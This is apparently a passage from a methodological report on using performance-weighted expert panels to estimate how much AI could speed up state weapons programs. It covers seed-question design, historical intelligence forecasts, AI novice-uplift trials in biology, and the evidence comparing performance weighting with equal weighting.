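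A weapons panel may have nobody who is both well informed about AI and well calibrated, and its target question resembles its seeds much less than the simulated questions resembled theirs. The agency therefore can't assume that the harsher score does no harm. Calculating the weights under both scores would be sensible. If the pooled chance is 5 percent under one and 14 percent under the other, the agency should see both figures.

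### A grid of eighteen seeds

The design effect formula also shows how to choose seeds. The next table gives the effective number of seeds when 18 seeds are drawn from different numbers of programs, assuming the programs are unrelated. Nobody has estimated the correlation within a weapons program, so the table includes three possible values.

| Programs | Seeds from each | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
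|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 7.4 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 10.8 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12.7 | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 3 | 15.4 | 12.7 | 9.2 |

Six programs with three seeds each provide about twice as much evidence as two programs with nine each, unless the correlation is weak. Adding programs also helps more than adding questions. At a correlation of 0.5, doubling the seeds from the same six programs to 36 raises the effective number from 12.7 to 17.5, while taking three seeds from each of twelve programs raises it to about 25. A cap of three seeds therefore seems reasonable, and it should apply per country rather than per project, because projects in the same country can share sources of error. Iraq's nuclear and missile projects, for example, were run by the same government, and inspectors faced the same concealment in both.

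An expert's errors on different programs can also share a cause. Someone who underestimates the cost of secret work will be wrong about spending in every program, so the analyst should also limit how often each kind of quantity appears. The grid below uses six kinds (durations, staff, spending, sites, percentages and inspection effort) three times each, and varies the decade and the type of weapon.

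| Source | Weapon type | Period | Three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Nuclear | 1940s | Months from authorization to the opening of a named site; staff in a named month; spending in a named quarter |
| US biological program | Biological | 1940s to 1960s | Staff in a named year; budget in a named year; number of sites open in a named year |
| South African program | Nuclear | 1970s to 1990s | Months between two dated decisions; number of facilities that inspectors listed; percentage of inspection missions before the 1993 disclosure |
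| Iraqi program | Missile | 1990s | Number of sites that inspectors visited in a named year; percentage of imported missiles that they verified physically; missions in a named year |
| Libyan program | Nuclear | 2000s | Months from renunciation to a named stage of verification; percentage of declared sites visited by a named date; missions in a named year |
| An international chemical weapons inspectorate | Chemical | Current year | Staff at year's end; spending for the year; number of inspections |

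The analyst would still have to find a reliable document for every entry in the grid. The Libyan row may be the hardest to fill. If no reliable document exists for an entry, its replacement should come from a program that isn't yet in the grid, since a fourth question about South Africa would add less. The last row covers figures that don't exist yet, so no panelist can remember them.

Each seed in the grid shares a program with two others and a kind of quantity with two more. If the correlation is 0.5 within a program and 0.3 within a kind of quantity, the 18 seeds count as 11 independent seeds. A correlation of 0.1 among all the remaining pairs would reduce that to about 9, and such a correlation might exist because every secret program surprises outsiders in similar ways. Even this carefully balanced set may therefore only just provide the ten or so independent seeds that a typical panel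 is supposed to have. Ten seeds from two or three programs would fall well short.

An inspector who worked in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, as Kelley did, would have to skip nine of the 18 seeds. As Colson and Cooke explain, EXCALIBUR would then reduce the power of everyone's scores to that of nine seeds, even before any adjustment for dependence.

Calleo recommends recording each seed's attributes when writing it, and reporting the effective number of seeds beside the actual number. The preprint also suggests using past data on the seed quantities, rather than the experts' answers, to estimate their correlation. That works for rainfall or oil prices, which are measured repeatedly, but a weapons program happens only once. The analyst will probably have to assume a few plausible design effects, such as 1.5 and 2, and should choose them before seeing any answers.

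## Whether skill on program history carries over to AI uplift

The 18 seeds in the grid concern weapons programs that ran without AI and the ordinary work of an inspectorate, but the agency's target question is about what AI would change. An expert could judge program history well and the effects of AI badly, and the scores would not show it. According to Hanea and Nane, one of the classical model's main assumptions is that people who do well on the seeds will also do well on the targets.

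### The baseline and the change

An expert who answers the target question makes two judgments. One concerns the baseline: how the program would go without AI, and which stages would take up most of the time. The other concerns the change: how much of each stage AI would save. If the stages follow one another, the judgments combine like this:

saving = Σ (stage's share of the baseline time) × (fraction of that stage AI saves)

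Suppose a ten-year program spends three years on research and design, five on building and equipping its sites, and two waiting for money and decisions. If AI cuts the research and design time by 40 percent and the building time by 10 percent but doesn't shorten the waiting, the program saves 1.7 years, or 17 percent.

An expert who is unsure about the history might put the research at two years or at four, with building taking up the rest of the time, which makes the answer 14 or 20 percent. An expert who is unsure about AI might think it would cut the research by 10 percent or by 70, which makes the answer 8 or 26 percent. In this example, which uses invented figures, uncertainty about AI changes the answer three times as much as uncertainty about history. Seed questions about history test only the expert's judgment about history.

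Many of the seeds don't test even that very directly, because a percentage doesn't depend on the program's length. Someone who expects the same program to take twenty years, divided in the same proportions, also answers 17 percent. The expert needs to know how the time divides among the stages, while most seeds in the grid are about totals, such as months, staff or spending. An analyst could replace some of these with questions about shares, such as what percentage of the time between a program's authorization and its first milestone had passed when its main site opened. The dates would come from the same records.

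Some past programs changed partway through, for example by gaining a foreign supplier or doubling their budget. But the files only show a program before and after the change, while the agency wants to compare the same program with and without AI. A program that sped up after gaining a supplier may have done so because its staff had learned from their mistakes.

There is still an argument for history seeds, because people may carry good or bad habits of stating uncertainty from one subject to another. A retired official whose ranges for staff numbers are much too narrow will probably give narrow ranges for AI as well. It is less clear that good calibration carries over, because former program scientists may have learned over a career how far to trust their judgment about a program, and few of them have had that kind of practice with AI.

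### What other panels show about transfer

One of the earliest experiments on this question, by Cooke, Mendel and Thijs (1988), compared experienced and inexperienced subjects on technical and general-knowledge questions. Practitioners of the classical model cite it as evidence that skill with general-knowledge questions doesn't predict skill in one's own field, so they take their seed questions from the experts' field. The seed questions for a weapons panel come from program history, but the panel also has to judge AI uplift, which is a different field.

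Hanea and Nane say nobody knows how far experts can extrapolate to a neighboring field. When a panel covers several disciplines, they want a balanced selection of seed questions from each, or separate panels with their own seed questions if there is enough money. They also cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities.

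That finding matters if the agency asks about each stage of the program separately. If AI turns out to be more useful for research than an expert expected, it will probably be more useful for planning construction too. The savings at different stages are therefore correlated, and someone has to estimate how strongly. The panelists with the best calibration scores may not be the right people to make that estimate.

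A study of the American steel industry shows how weighting can fail when an expert's knowledge is uneven. In *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) asked eight specialists 23 target questions about the flow of iron and steel through the economy, and nine seed questions. Cooke's method gave the top expert a weight of 0.299 and the bottom one less than 0.001. One target question asked how much pig iron, the crude iron from a blast furnace, goes to the main type of steelmaking furnace. The top expert put it below half. The other seven said that most of it goes there, and published statistics supported them. The top expert's large weight made the pooled distribution nearly flat.

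Dong and colleagues suspect that this expert knew one part of the industry, such as recycling, much better than another. They suggest giving each expert a separate weight for each area, which would require more seeds in every area. One wrong answer out of 23 is weak evidence about the method as a whole. But the steel team had data that let them see the mistake and correct it, and the agency will have no such data on AI uplift.

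Hanea and Nane's example of a panel on oyster disease suggests how to choose seeds when the target is new. The target was the effect of a parasite on a species of oyster, a combination so recent that no data existed. The organizers used seeds about the same parasite in a different oyster and about a different parasite in the same oyster, so each seed shared half of the target. For the agency, questions about weapons programs without AI cover one half of the target, and questions about the effect of AI on other kinds of work could cover the other. The history seeds match their target a little less closely than the oyster seeds did, because both kinds of oyster seed were about the effect of a parasite on an oyster, while a question about the budget of an old program isn't about an effect.

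### What earlier forecasts of weapons programs got wrong

The baseline is a forecast about a program nobody has seen, so it matters whether people who know some programs can judge one they don't know. Declassified intelligence estimates offer a few tests. On 1 July 1949, the CIA reported that the Soviet Union might have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August. In a Special National Intelligence Estimate dated 26 August 1964, US analysts judged that a site in western China could be ready for a nuclear test in about two months. They couldn't rule out a test that year but, on balance, expected it after the end of 1964. China tested its first device on 16 October 1964.

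Analysts also underestimated Iraq's nuclear program at first. According to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), an official American study, the coalition's target list contained two nuclear sites when the bombing began in January 1991, and inspectors later found more than twenty. Analysts then overestimated the program in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, in which most US agencies judged that Iraq had restarted it and would probably have a weapon within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The Iraq Survey Group later found that the program had ended in 1991 and found no concerted effort to restart it.

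The errors ran in both directions, so no simple correction would have fixed them. Someone who had learned from the Soviet, Chinese and earlier Iraqi cases to assume that programs are further along than they look would have been even more wrong about Iraq in 2002. Something like this seems to have happened, since analysts who remembered missing most of Iraq's program in 1991 were more willing to believe in a hidden one.

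The 2002 error may be less relevant to the agency, which assumes in its question that the program exists. In the remaining cases, a real program was faster or larger than analysts thought, which suggests that a panel's baseline could be too slow. But these cases are famous because they were surprises, and historians write less about estimates that turned out to be right. Institutions also made these estimates, so we can't tell from them whether individuals who judged one program well also judged the next one well.

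The estimates would score quite differently as seeds. If the CIA's "earliest possible" date in 1949 stands for a 5th percentile, the Soviet test fell in the lowest bin, which is a serious miss. The Chinese test came earlier than analysts thought likely but within the range they considered possible. These outcomes can't serve as seeds now because anyone on a weapons panel will know all of them.

### The 2005 survey of weapons experts

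A 2005 survey shows how weapons experts as a group handle probabilities. Senator Richard Lugar and his staff approached 132 specialists in nonproliferation and national security, and 85 answered questions about the spread and use of weapons of mass destruction. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reanalyzed the answers in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The experts' median probabilities for the next ten years were 20 percent for a nuclear attack anywhere in the world, 20 percent for a major biological terrorist attack, 15 percent for a chemical one and 40 percent for a radiological one. Booker and colleagues count no such attack since the survey.

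Booker and colleagues conclude that the experts predicted poorly, and argue that most answers should have been below 10 percent. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. If the four risks were independent, the medians would imply a 33 percent chance of no attack of any kind in ten years. The averages, which were higher than most of the medians, would imply 20 percent. At those odds, the absence of attacks isn't very surprising, and it would be even less so if the risks are related. In Booker and colleagues' own illustration, combining the answers with the absence of attacks lowered the average probability of a nuclear attack within ten years only from 29.2 to 23.2 percent.

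The questions about new nuclear states are a better test because they ask for a number. The median expert expected two new nuclear powers within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Only North Korea, which tested its first device in October 2006, could count as a new nuclear power. The 63 answers to the twenty-year question ranged from 0 to 50. These experts expected far more successful programs than there were, whereas the analysts of 1949 and 1964 had expected success to take longer than it did.

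The survey asked for single numbers without ranges, so nobody can compute calibration scores from it. Some answers suggest that the experts had trouble with probabilities. About 12 percent of the answers on attacks fell between 50 and 59 percent, compared with 4 percent in each of the neighboring groups, and Booker and colleagues suspect that many experts wrote 50. People often write 50 to mean that they have no idea.

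Booker and colleagues also reconstructed 651 individual answers from the published charts. The type of weapon and the length of the period together explained 8 percent of the variation among them. The charts don't show what explained the rest, but much of it must have depended on who was answering. If a panel on AI uplift is similarly divided, its result will depend heavily on the weights given to its experts. Lugar had warned readers that his survey was not a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues found that most of the documents citing it omitted the warning.

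### Trials of what help can do

The Nth Country Experiment is closer in form to the question about AI uplift. An American weapons laboratory hired three young physicists with no weapons experience to see how far they could get toward a weapon design using only public information. The work ran from 1964 to 1967 and took about three person-years. The declassified summary is heavily censored, but the laboratory's reviewers apparently judged the paper design credible.

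The experiment had no comparison group, and the physicists only had to succeed on paper. Iraq employed thousands of people for about a decade without completing a weapon. A panelist who judged the speed of a whole program by the three physicists would be badly wrong, and one who judged it by a modern AI model's test results could make the same mistake.

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, has since run a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of laboratory tasks for eight weeks. Half had only the internet, and the others also had the leading AI models of the time. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6 percent) who had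 only the internet.

The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. On one task they finished about six days sooner, the result most like the agency's target, but no other task showed a significant time saving.

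*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts of these results from 77 people: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows their median forecasts for completing all three core tasks. The last column is the median forecast with AI divided by the median forecast without it.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
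|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists did worst, on tasks from their own field. Most of their error was in the baseline: they expected almost a third of the novices to succeed with the internet alone, more than four times the true share. Perhaps people who do such work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. Their view of the change was no worse than anyone else's. In relative terms they expected the smallest effect from AI, and their ratio is close to Hong and colleagues' pooled estimates. In percentage points, the superforecasters expected a slightly smaller effect, 8 points against 10. (A ratio of two medians isn't the median of the individual ratios, so this comparison is rough.)

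These results make it harder to assume that former program scientists will at least get the baseline right. They also show why the analyst should score the two judgments separately. The virologists' forecast for the AI group was the furthest from the truth, and scoring that number alone would have made their view of AI look the most exaggerated. The differences between groups could still be due to chance, since a test of the virologists against everyone else on the AI figure gave a p-value of 0.065.

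Parry and colleagues also came close to a seed exercise. They scored everyone on 12 questions with known outcomes and picked out the top fifth, made up of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Before they learned the results, the full group gave a median probability of 0.3 percent for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the top scorers gave 0.18 percent. But the top scorers' answers varied almost as widely as everyone else's, so doing well on the 12 questions evidently didn't lead people to agree about the larger risk.

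### When forecasters expected too little of AI

The errors were in the opposite direction on a different kind of question about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated when an AI model would match a leading team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most of them said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

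The forecasters in that study were chosen for their strong records on geopolitical questions, so the two studies together happen to test whether that skill carries over to AI uplift. Superforecasters were the most accurate group at predicting the results of the laboratory trial, but they were about as wrong as the specialists about the written test. General skill with probabilities seems to have helped with one question about AI and not with the other, although two questions can't establish a pattern.

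The same survey asked for the kind of judgments the agency wants. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. Some months later, after AI had matched them, Parry and colleagues put a similar question to their own panel, and the median was again 0.3 percent. The panels and the exact definitions differed, so the later group may have been less worried from the start. But experts may also predict how much a development in AI would change the risk and then not adjust their estimates to match once it happens, which would make any panel's judgments of AI uplift harder to trust.

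Written tests and laboratory work can produce very different results even for the same generation of models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert results. The AI models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices weren't making full use of them.

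An expert who thought in the summer of 2025 that AI would quadruple a novice's chances would have been right about the computer tasks and badly wrong about the laboratory. An analyst who drew seed questions from only one kind of trial would therefore reward optimists or pessimists, depending on which kind it was. A fair set would need both kinds, and it would mostly test whether experts can tell which kinds of work AI helps with. The formula for the saving represents this help as the fraction AI saves at each stage.

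### What these results can't stand in for

AI might help a trained state team less than it helps novices, because the team already knows most of the information a model can provide, or more, because the team asks better questions and recognizes wrong answers. The Active Site trial provides little evidence for either possibility. On the one task with enough successes to analyze, Hong and colleagues found no sign that the effect of AI depended on prior experience in biology or with AI, but almost all of the participants were beginners.

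The tasks were also short, and the models are no longer current. A researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, helped run the Active Site trial and said that four new frontier models appeared while it was running. A ten-year program would use many generations of models, most of which don't exist yet, so the panel also has to judge how fast AI will improve. The forecasts of the virology test show how hard that is. After learning the Active Site results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6 and 7.5 percent, a narrow spread given how far off the same people had been a few months earlier.

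Forecasters don't think trial results carry over in full. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which novices succeeded 25 percent of the time with AI and 5 percent without it. The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk roughly doubled, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, although the novices' success rate was five times as high with AI.

The published results are also useless as seeds, because anyone fit to serve on the panel could have read about them.

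### New seeds from unpublished trials

Unpublished trials don't have this problem. The METR researcher proposes running one about every six months. The agency could ask the organizers for the design of the next trial, put questions about its outcome to the panel, and wait for the results. The Active Site forecasts show that this is practical, and METR's account calls such advance predictions a very useful reference point. Using a finished but unpublished trial would be quicker. Zhang and colleagues mention that AI companies run such studies when they test new models. A company could give its results to the analyst under seal some weeks before publishing them, though someone with no stake in the outcome should check the figures first.

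Each trial should yield one set of questions about the group without AI and another about the difference AI made, so that the analyst can score the baseline and the change separately. The questions should be about success rates, times or numbers of attempts, and leave out any task details the panel doesn't need. Completion of a whole sequence is a poor choice when few people manage it, because four successes could easily have been none, and a true value of zero causes the scoring problems that the reef panel ran into. The share of participants who reach an intermediate step, or the average number of days they need, would be safer.

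Experts also need to know the size of the trial, because its result is partly luck. If the true success rate with AI had been 10 percent, a group of 77 would still have produced four successes or fewer about one time in nine. An expert who correctly forecast 10 percent could therefore see a measured rate of only about 5 percent. Experts' ranges should allow for this, and the instructions should include that requirement. Luck doesn't explain the gap between the result and the forecasts of 27 percent, which would have meant about 21 successes.

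Trials with expert teams would be closer to the agency's question but much harder to run. The METR researcher points out that experts are hard to recruit, success in new research is hard to define, and dangerous subjects need more oversight. Even the trial with novices cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up. A weapons panel might do better to use trials from outside weapons work. Researchers have begun to measure how AI affects software developers and other professionals in their everyday work, and a state program employs many engineers, planners and buyers who do similar work. These trials involve skilled people, carry little risk, and are common enough that some will always have results due soon.

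As with weapons programs, adding trials helps more than adding questions about each trial. If questions about the same trial have a correlation of 0.5, three questions on each of five unrelated trials would count as about ten independent seeds. With one suitable trial every six months, an agency would need at least two years to collect five trials, so a panel that meets sooner will have many seeds about history but only a few about AI.

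## What tests of performance weighting against equal weighting have found

An analyst can compare performance weighting with equal weighting on the seed questions that set the weights, on other seed questions held back for testing, or on target questions whose answers later became known. An agency would most want the third kind of result, but it is rare because people consult experts about quantities they can't measure. Almost all the evidence therefore comes from seed questions.

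### Results on the seeds that set the weights

Performance weighting nearly always scores higher than equal weighting on the calibration questions used to set the weights. Cooke and Goossens scored the pooled distributions from both methods in 45 panels by multiplying calibration by information, and equal weighting scored higher in only one. In the 33 later panels that Colson and Cooke analyzed, equal weighting again scored higher in only one, and the performance-weighted score was typically 3.4 times the equal-weighted score.

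These higher scores prove little, because the analyst picks the cut-off that maximizes this product on the same seeds. One of the 45 panels judged how much space debris there would be over the next ten years, and its seeds were yearly counts of tracked debris particles from 1961 to 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly counts and assumed steady growth, but the real counts fluctuated. Cooke and Goossens call this choice of seeds unsuccessful because the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply. Performance weighting still scored higher than equal weighting, 0.25 to 0.14.

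Equal weighting can also be poorly calibrated. In seven of the same 45 panels, its pooled distribution had a calibration score of 0.05 or less. In a study of how radioactive particles settle on surfaces, 13 of the 14 true values lay above the equal-weighted medians. The equal-weighted distribution scored 0.001, while the performance-weighted distribution, which was a single expert's, scored 0.52. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it can't remove an error that most of the panel shares, and scientists who spent their careers in similar programs may well share some errors.

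### The dispute over held-out seeds

In 2008 Robert Clemen tested whether performance weighting kept its advantage on questions that were not used to set the weights. He removed one seed from a panel, recomputed the weights from the others, used them to predict the missing seed, and repeated this for every seed. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 panels. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would still win at least 9 about one time in five, so his test did not show which method was better. Lin and Cheng then extended the test to 28 panels and found a statistically significant advantage for performance weighting. A year later they extended it to 40 panels and found no significant difference.

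Cooke objects that removing one seed at a time biases the test against performance weights. Colson and Cooke explain why with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80 percent and another puts it at 20. After five heads and five tails, the evidence favors neither expert, so each gets half the weight and the pooled chance of heads is 50 percent. Now the analyst removes one of the tails. The remaining five heads and four tails favor the first expert by four to one, and the pooled chance of heads rises:

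0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The analyst then tests this pool on the missing tail, to which it gives only 32 percent. Removing a head instead shifts the pool toward tails, so it gives the missing head only 32 percent too. Over all ten tosses, the pools tested this way give the actual results about a hundredth of the probability that the original pool gave them.

The example uses simpler weights than Cooke's, but the bias is real. For a new toss of a fair coin, weights based on nine earlier tosses would on average give 50 percent to the side that came up. The figure falls to 32 percent in the example only because removing a tail from a balanced set leaves more heads than tails. Any test that divides a fixed set of seed questions has some of this bias. When two of the ten tosses are removed instead of one, the average is 38 percent.

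Faulty software made the dispute harder to settle. Lin and Cheng reported a product of 0.000006 for performance weights in the space debris panel, even with the full set of seeds, while Cooke and Goossens reported 0.25. Cooke lists many such discrepancies and could not identify six of Lin and Cheng's 28 panels. He concedes that some older published values came from a program that handled very low scores badly.

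Verified code did not always improve the results for Cooke's method. Flandoli and colleagues (2011) found that performance weights scored slightly higher than equal weights, 0.377 to 0.365, on held-out seed questions from a panel on Vesuvius. Cooke compared this with results from verified code, in which performance weights scored lower, 0.231 to 0.380.

Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) wrote the code that Cooke trusts. They tried every way of dividing the seeds in 62 data sets into training and held-out sets, and performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 45. A panel with ten seeds can be split in 1,022 ways, and one with 17 seeds in 131,070, which takes a fast computer more than a day to process. After a few corrections, the code agreed exactly with EXCALIBUR, and Colson and Cooke applied it to their 33 panels. For each panel, they computed the average product of the calibration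 and information scores on the held-out seeds, then divided the result under performance weights by the result under equal weights. A ratio above 1 favors performance weighting.

| Share of seeds that set the weights | Wins for performance weighting, of 33 | Typical ratio | Chance of that many wins if the methods were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1.25 | 24% |
| 40% | 20 | 1.26 | 15% |
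| 60% | 24 | 1.31 | 0.7% |
| 80% | 26 | 1.44 | 0.1% |

Colson and Cooke prefer the 80 percent split because its weights vary less and resemble those a panel would use. The typical ratio at that split is 1.44, compared with 3.4 on the seeds that set the weights, so most of the apparent advantage disappears on new questions. With 40 percent of the seeds or fewer, the number of wins could easily be due to luck. The same may be true for a weapons panel whose ten seeds count as only three or four independent ones.

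The figure of 0.1 percent also depends on the 33 panels being independent. According to Cooke's list, eight of them judged the effectiveness of grants for the same American foundation, and six of those eight were about children's health insurance. Performance weighting won all eight. If they are counted as a single panel, it won 19 of 26. Chance alone would match or beat that about 1.4 percent of the time, so the evidence is weaker but still decent.

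*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the collection to 49 panels, including the earlier 33. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of them at the 80 percent split, with a typical ratio of 1.63. Cooke or people who have worked with him ran most of the favorable tests, but the data are public, so anyone can check them.

The tests by Eggstaff's team and by Colson and Cooke cover only global weights. They don't show whether item weights, which could give more influence to panelists who know AI, would do as well on held-out questions.

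### Narrower ranges and more surprises

Performance weighting outperforms equal weighting in these tests because it scores higher on information, even though it scores lower on calibration. At the 80 percent split, Colson and Cooke found that its calibration score was about three quarters of equal weighting's, while its information score was about twice as high. Multiplying these ratios gives about 1.5, close to the typical ratio of 1.44. In the larger collection, Cooke and colleagues report an average held-out calibration score of 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights.

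The equally weighted distributions had an average information score of about 0.5, and performance weighting doubled it. Halving a range adds roughly 0.6 to the score, so a gain of 0.5 means the performance-weighted ranges were perhaps 40 percent narrower.

Suppose the equally weighted distribution for AI uplift has a 95th percentile of 40 percent, and the performance-weighted one has a 95th percentile of 28 percent. An agency that tightens its controls whenever the chance of a saving above 30 percent exceeds one in twenty would do so under equal weighting but not under performance weighting. If the narrower performance-weighted range is accurate, using it has kept the agency from tightening controls needlessly. If that range is too narrow, the agency has failed to act on a risk that met its threshold.

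The lower calibration scores are a reason to worry that the ranges are too narrow. With ten seed questions, the 80 percent split leaves two for testing. A distribution whose 90 percent ranges miss one time in ten has an average calibration score of 0.56 on two seeds. Misses alone would lower that average by a quarter if the ranges missed about 27 percent of the time. Medians that are too high or too low also reduce the score, so the real miss rate may be lower. But if misses explain the whole drop and fall equally on both sides, the chance of a saving above 28 percent would be closer to 13 percent than to 5 percent.

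Multiplying the two scores hides this problem. On two test seeds, a distribution with twice the information would tie with a perfectly calibrated one even if its 90 percent ranges missed 47 percent of the time, though no agency would regard the two as equally good. Misses lower the score more on longer tests, and performance weighting still outperformed equal weighting on 22 of 33 panels when Colson and Cooke held back half the seeds, so its success doesn't depend entirely on short tests. But the model also sets its cut-off to maximize this product, while equal weighting isn't optimized for any score. Comparing them on the product therefore gives performance weighting an advantage that another measure might not.

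Neither score reflects how far a true value falls outside a range. If the 95th percentile is 28 percent, true savings of 29 and 80 percent count as the same miss. Cooke and Goossens list insensitivity to the tails among their reasons for choosing their information measure. This insensitivity makes sense for comparing experts, but the agency cares most about the tail.

*Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, by Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, compared the two methods using the reef study described earlier, with its 58 experts divided into eight groups. Performance weighting produced narrower ranges than equal weighting, with informativeness scores of 1.56 and 1.68 for the two kinds of optimized weights, compared with 1.14 for equal weights. The median calibration score was the same for all three. However, the study used the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

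Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and say it isn't guaranteed elsewhere. They warn that the classical model scores all four bins together, so it isn't mainly designed to prevent true values from falling outside the 90 percent ranges. It can therefore give odd results for a decision-maker who cares most about those misses. But they think it suits distributions that feed into a simulation, as SaferAI's do, because the simulation draws on the whole distribution.

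### Panels on terrorism, and one that failed

Two of the 33 panels come closest to a weapons panel. Willy Aspinall, who has run many classical-model studies, questioned 12 experts about biological terrorism for English health authorities, using 12 seeds. Vicki Bier, a risk analyst, ran a terrorism panel with seven experts and ten seeds for the University of Wisconsin and CREATE, an American center that studies terrorism risk. The table compares them with the panel on which performance weighting did worst, a panel on the effectiveness of surgery that Colson and Cooke call San Diego.

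| | Biological terrorism | CREATE | San Diego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and seeds | 12 and 12 | 7 and 10 | 8 and 10 |
| Calibration, equal weights | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Calibration, performance weights | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Information, equal weights | 0.24 | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| Information, performance weights | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Ratio of products on the same seeds | 4.2 | about 9 | 1.7 |
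| Ratio on held-out seeds, 80% split | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.44 |

Performance weighting did well in the panel on biological terrorism at every split, and its lead generally grew as more seeds went into the weights. (The published table gives a ratio of 0.453 at the 60 percent split. This is almost certainly a misprint for 1.453, because only the higher figure fits the panel's average and the number of wins reported for that split.)

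The CREATE panel is weaker evidence for performance weighting. Performance weighting did worse than equal weighting when 40 percent of the seeds or fewer were used to set the weights, and its average ratio over all splits was 1.01, practically a tie. Yet CREATE had the highest ratio of the three panels on the seeds used to set the weights, so a high ratio on those seeds is a poor guide to how the weights will do on new questions.

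The San Diego study is the clearest example of how testing performance weighting only on the seeds used to set the weights can mislead. On those seeds, it comfortably beat equal weighting and had an excellent calibration score, but on held-out seeds it lost at every split. Colson and Cooke point to two unusual features: the best expert did much worse than the performance-weighted pool, and the equally weighted distribution was more informative than the performance-weighted one.

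The quality of the best expert generally seems to matter. Across the 33 panels, the held-out ratio was correlated with the best expert's calibration score (0.50), but only weakly with the number of experts. The typical ratio was 1.54 in panels whose best expert scored above 0.05 and 1.14 in the others. The best experts in the San Diego and CREATE panels scored only 0.03 and 0.02. Performance weighting did worse than equal weighting in one of these panels and better in the other, so a weak best expert is a reason to doubt that performance weighting will do better, but doesn't rule it out.

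A panel's subject doesn't predict how well performance weighting will do either. Performance weighting had a held-out ratio of 2.6 in a panel on the volcanic island of Tristan da Cunha and 0.84 in one on volcanoes near Naples. An agency therefore can't assume that a weapons panel would produce results like those of the two terrorism panels, neither of which dealt with AI.

### Whether the differences between experts are real

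If experts' scores differ only by luck, weighting by score adds noise. Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences were only luck by shuffling answers within each of 49 panels. They created an artificial expert by taking the answer to each seed question from a randomly chosen panelist, then created another from the remaining answers, and so on until they had used every answer. They did this 1,000 times for each panel. If the differences were only luck, the real panels' scores should look like those of the shuffled panels.

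The real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 cases, where chance would produce two or three. It was above the shuffled panels' median in 42. Cooke and colleagues conclude that experts really do differ, but estimate that it would be wrong to reject luck as an explanation in about 11 of the 49 panels.

They also argue that equal weighting assumes the differences between panelists are luck, so anyone who rejects that explanation must also reject equal weighting. But an analyst can believe some panelists are better than others and still choose equal weights, because ten seed questions aren't enough to show which ones.

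Related seeds could also produce the result even if no expert has lasting skill. When one mistake about a program gives a panelist a terrible score, shuffling mixes that panelist's answers with those of colleagues who judged the program correctly. The artificial experts' scores are then closer together than the real ones. The test can't distinguish this from a general difference in skill at stating uncertainty, which is what a weapons panel would need its seeds to measure.

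*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* summarizes a more basic objection from Bolger and Rowe (2015), who consider ten seed questions too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated. They say that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. They also point out that the weights are uncertain, a problem equal weighting avoids.

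Evidence from many panels partly answers them. Calibration scores within a panel often differ by a factor of thousands, and ten independent seeds are enough to tell an expert like A from one like B. Performance weighting's wins over equal weighting on held-out seeds also show that rough weights can help on average, though the weights of any particular panel may still be unreliable.

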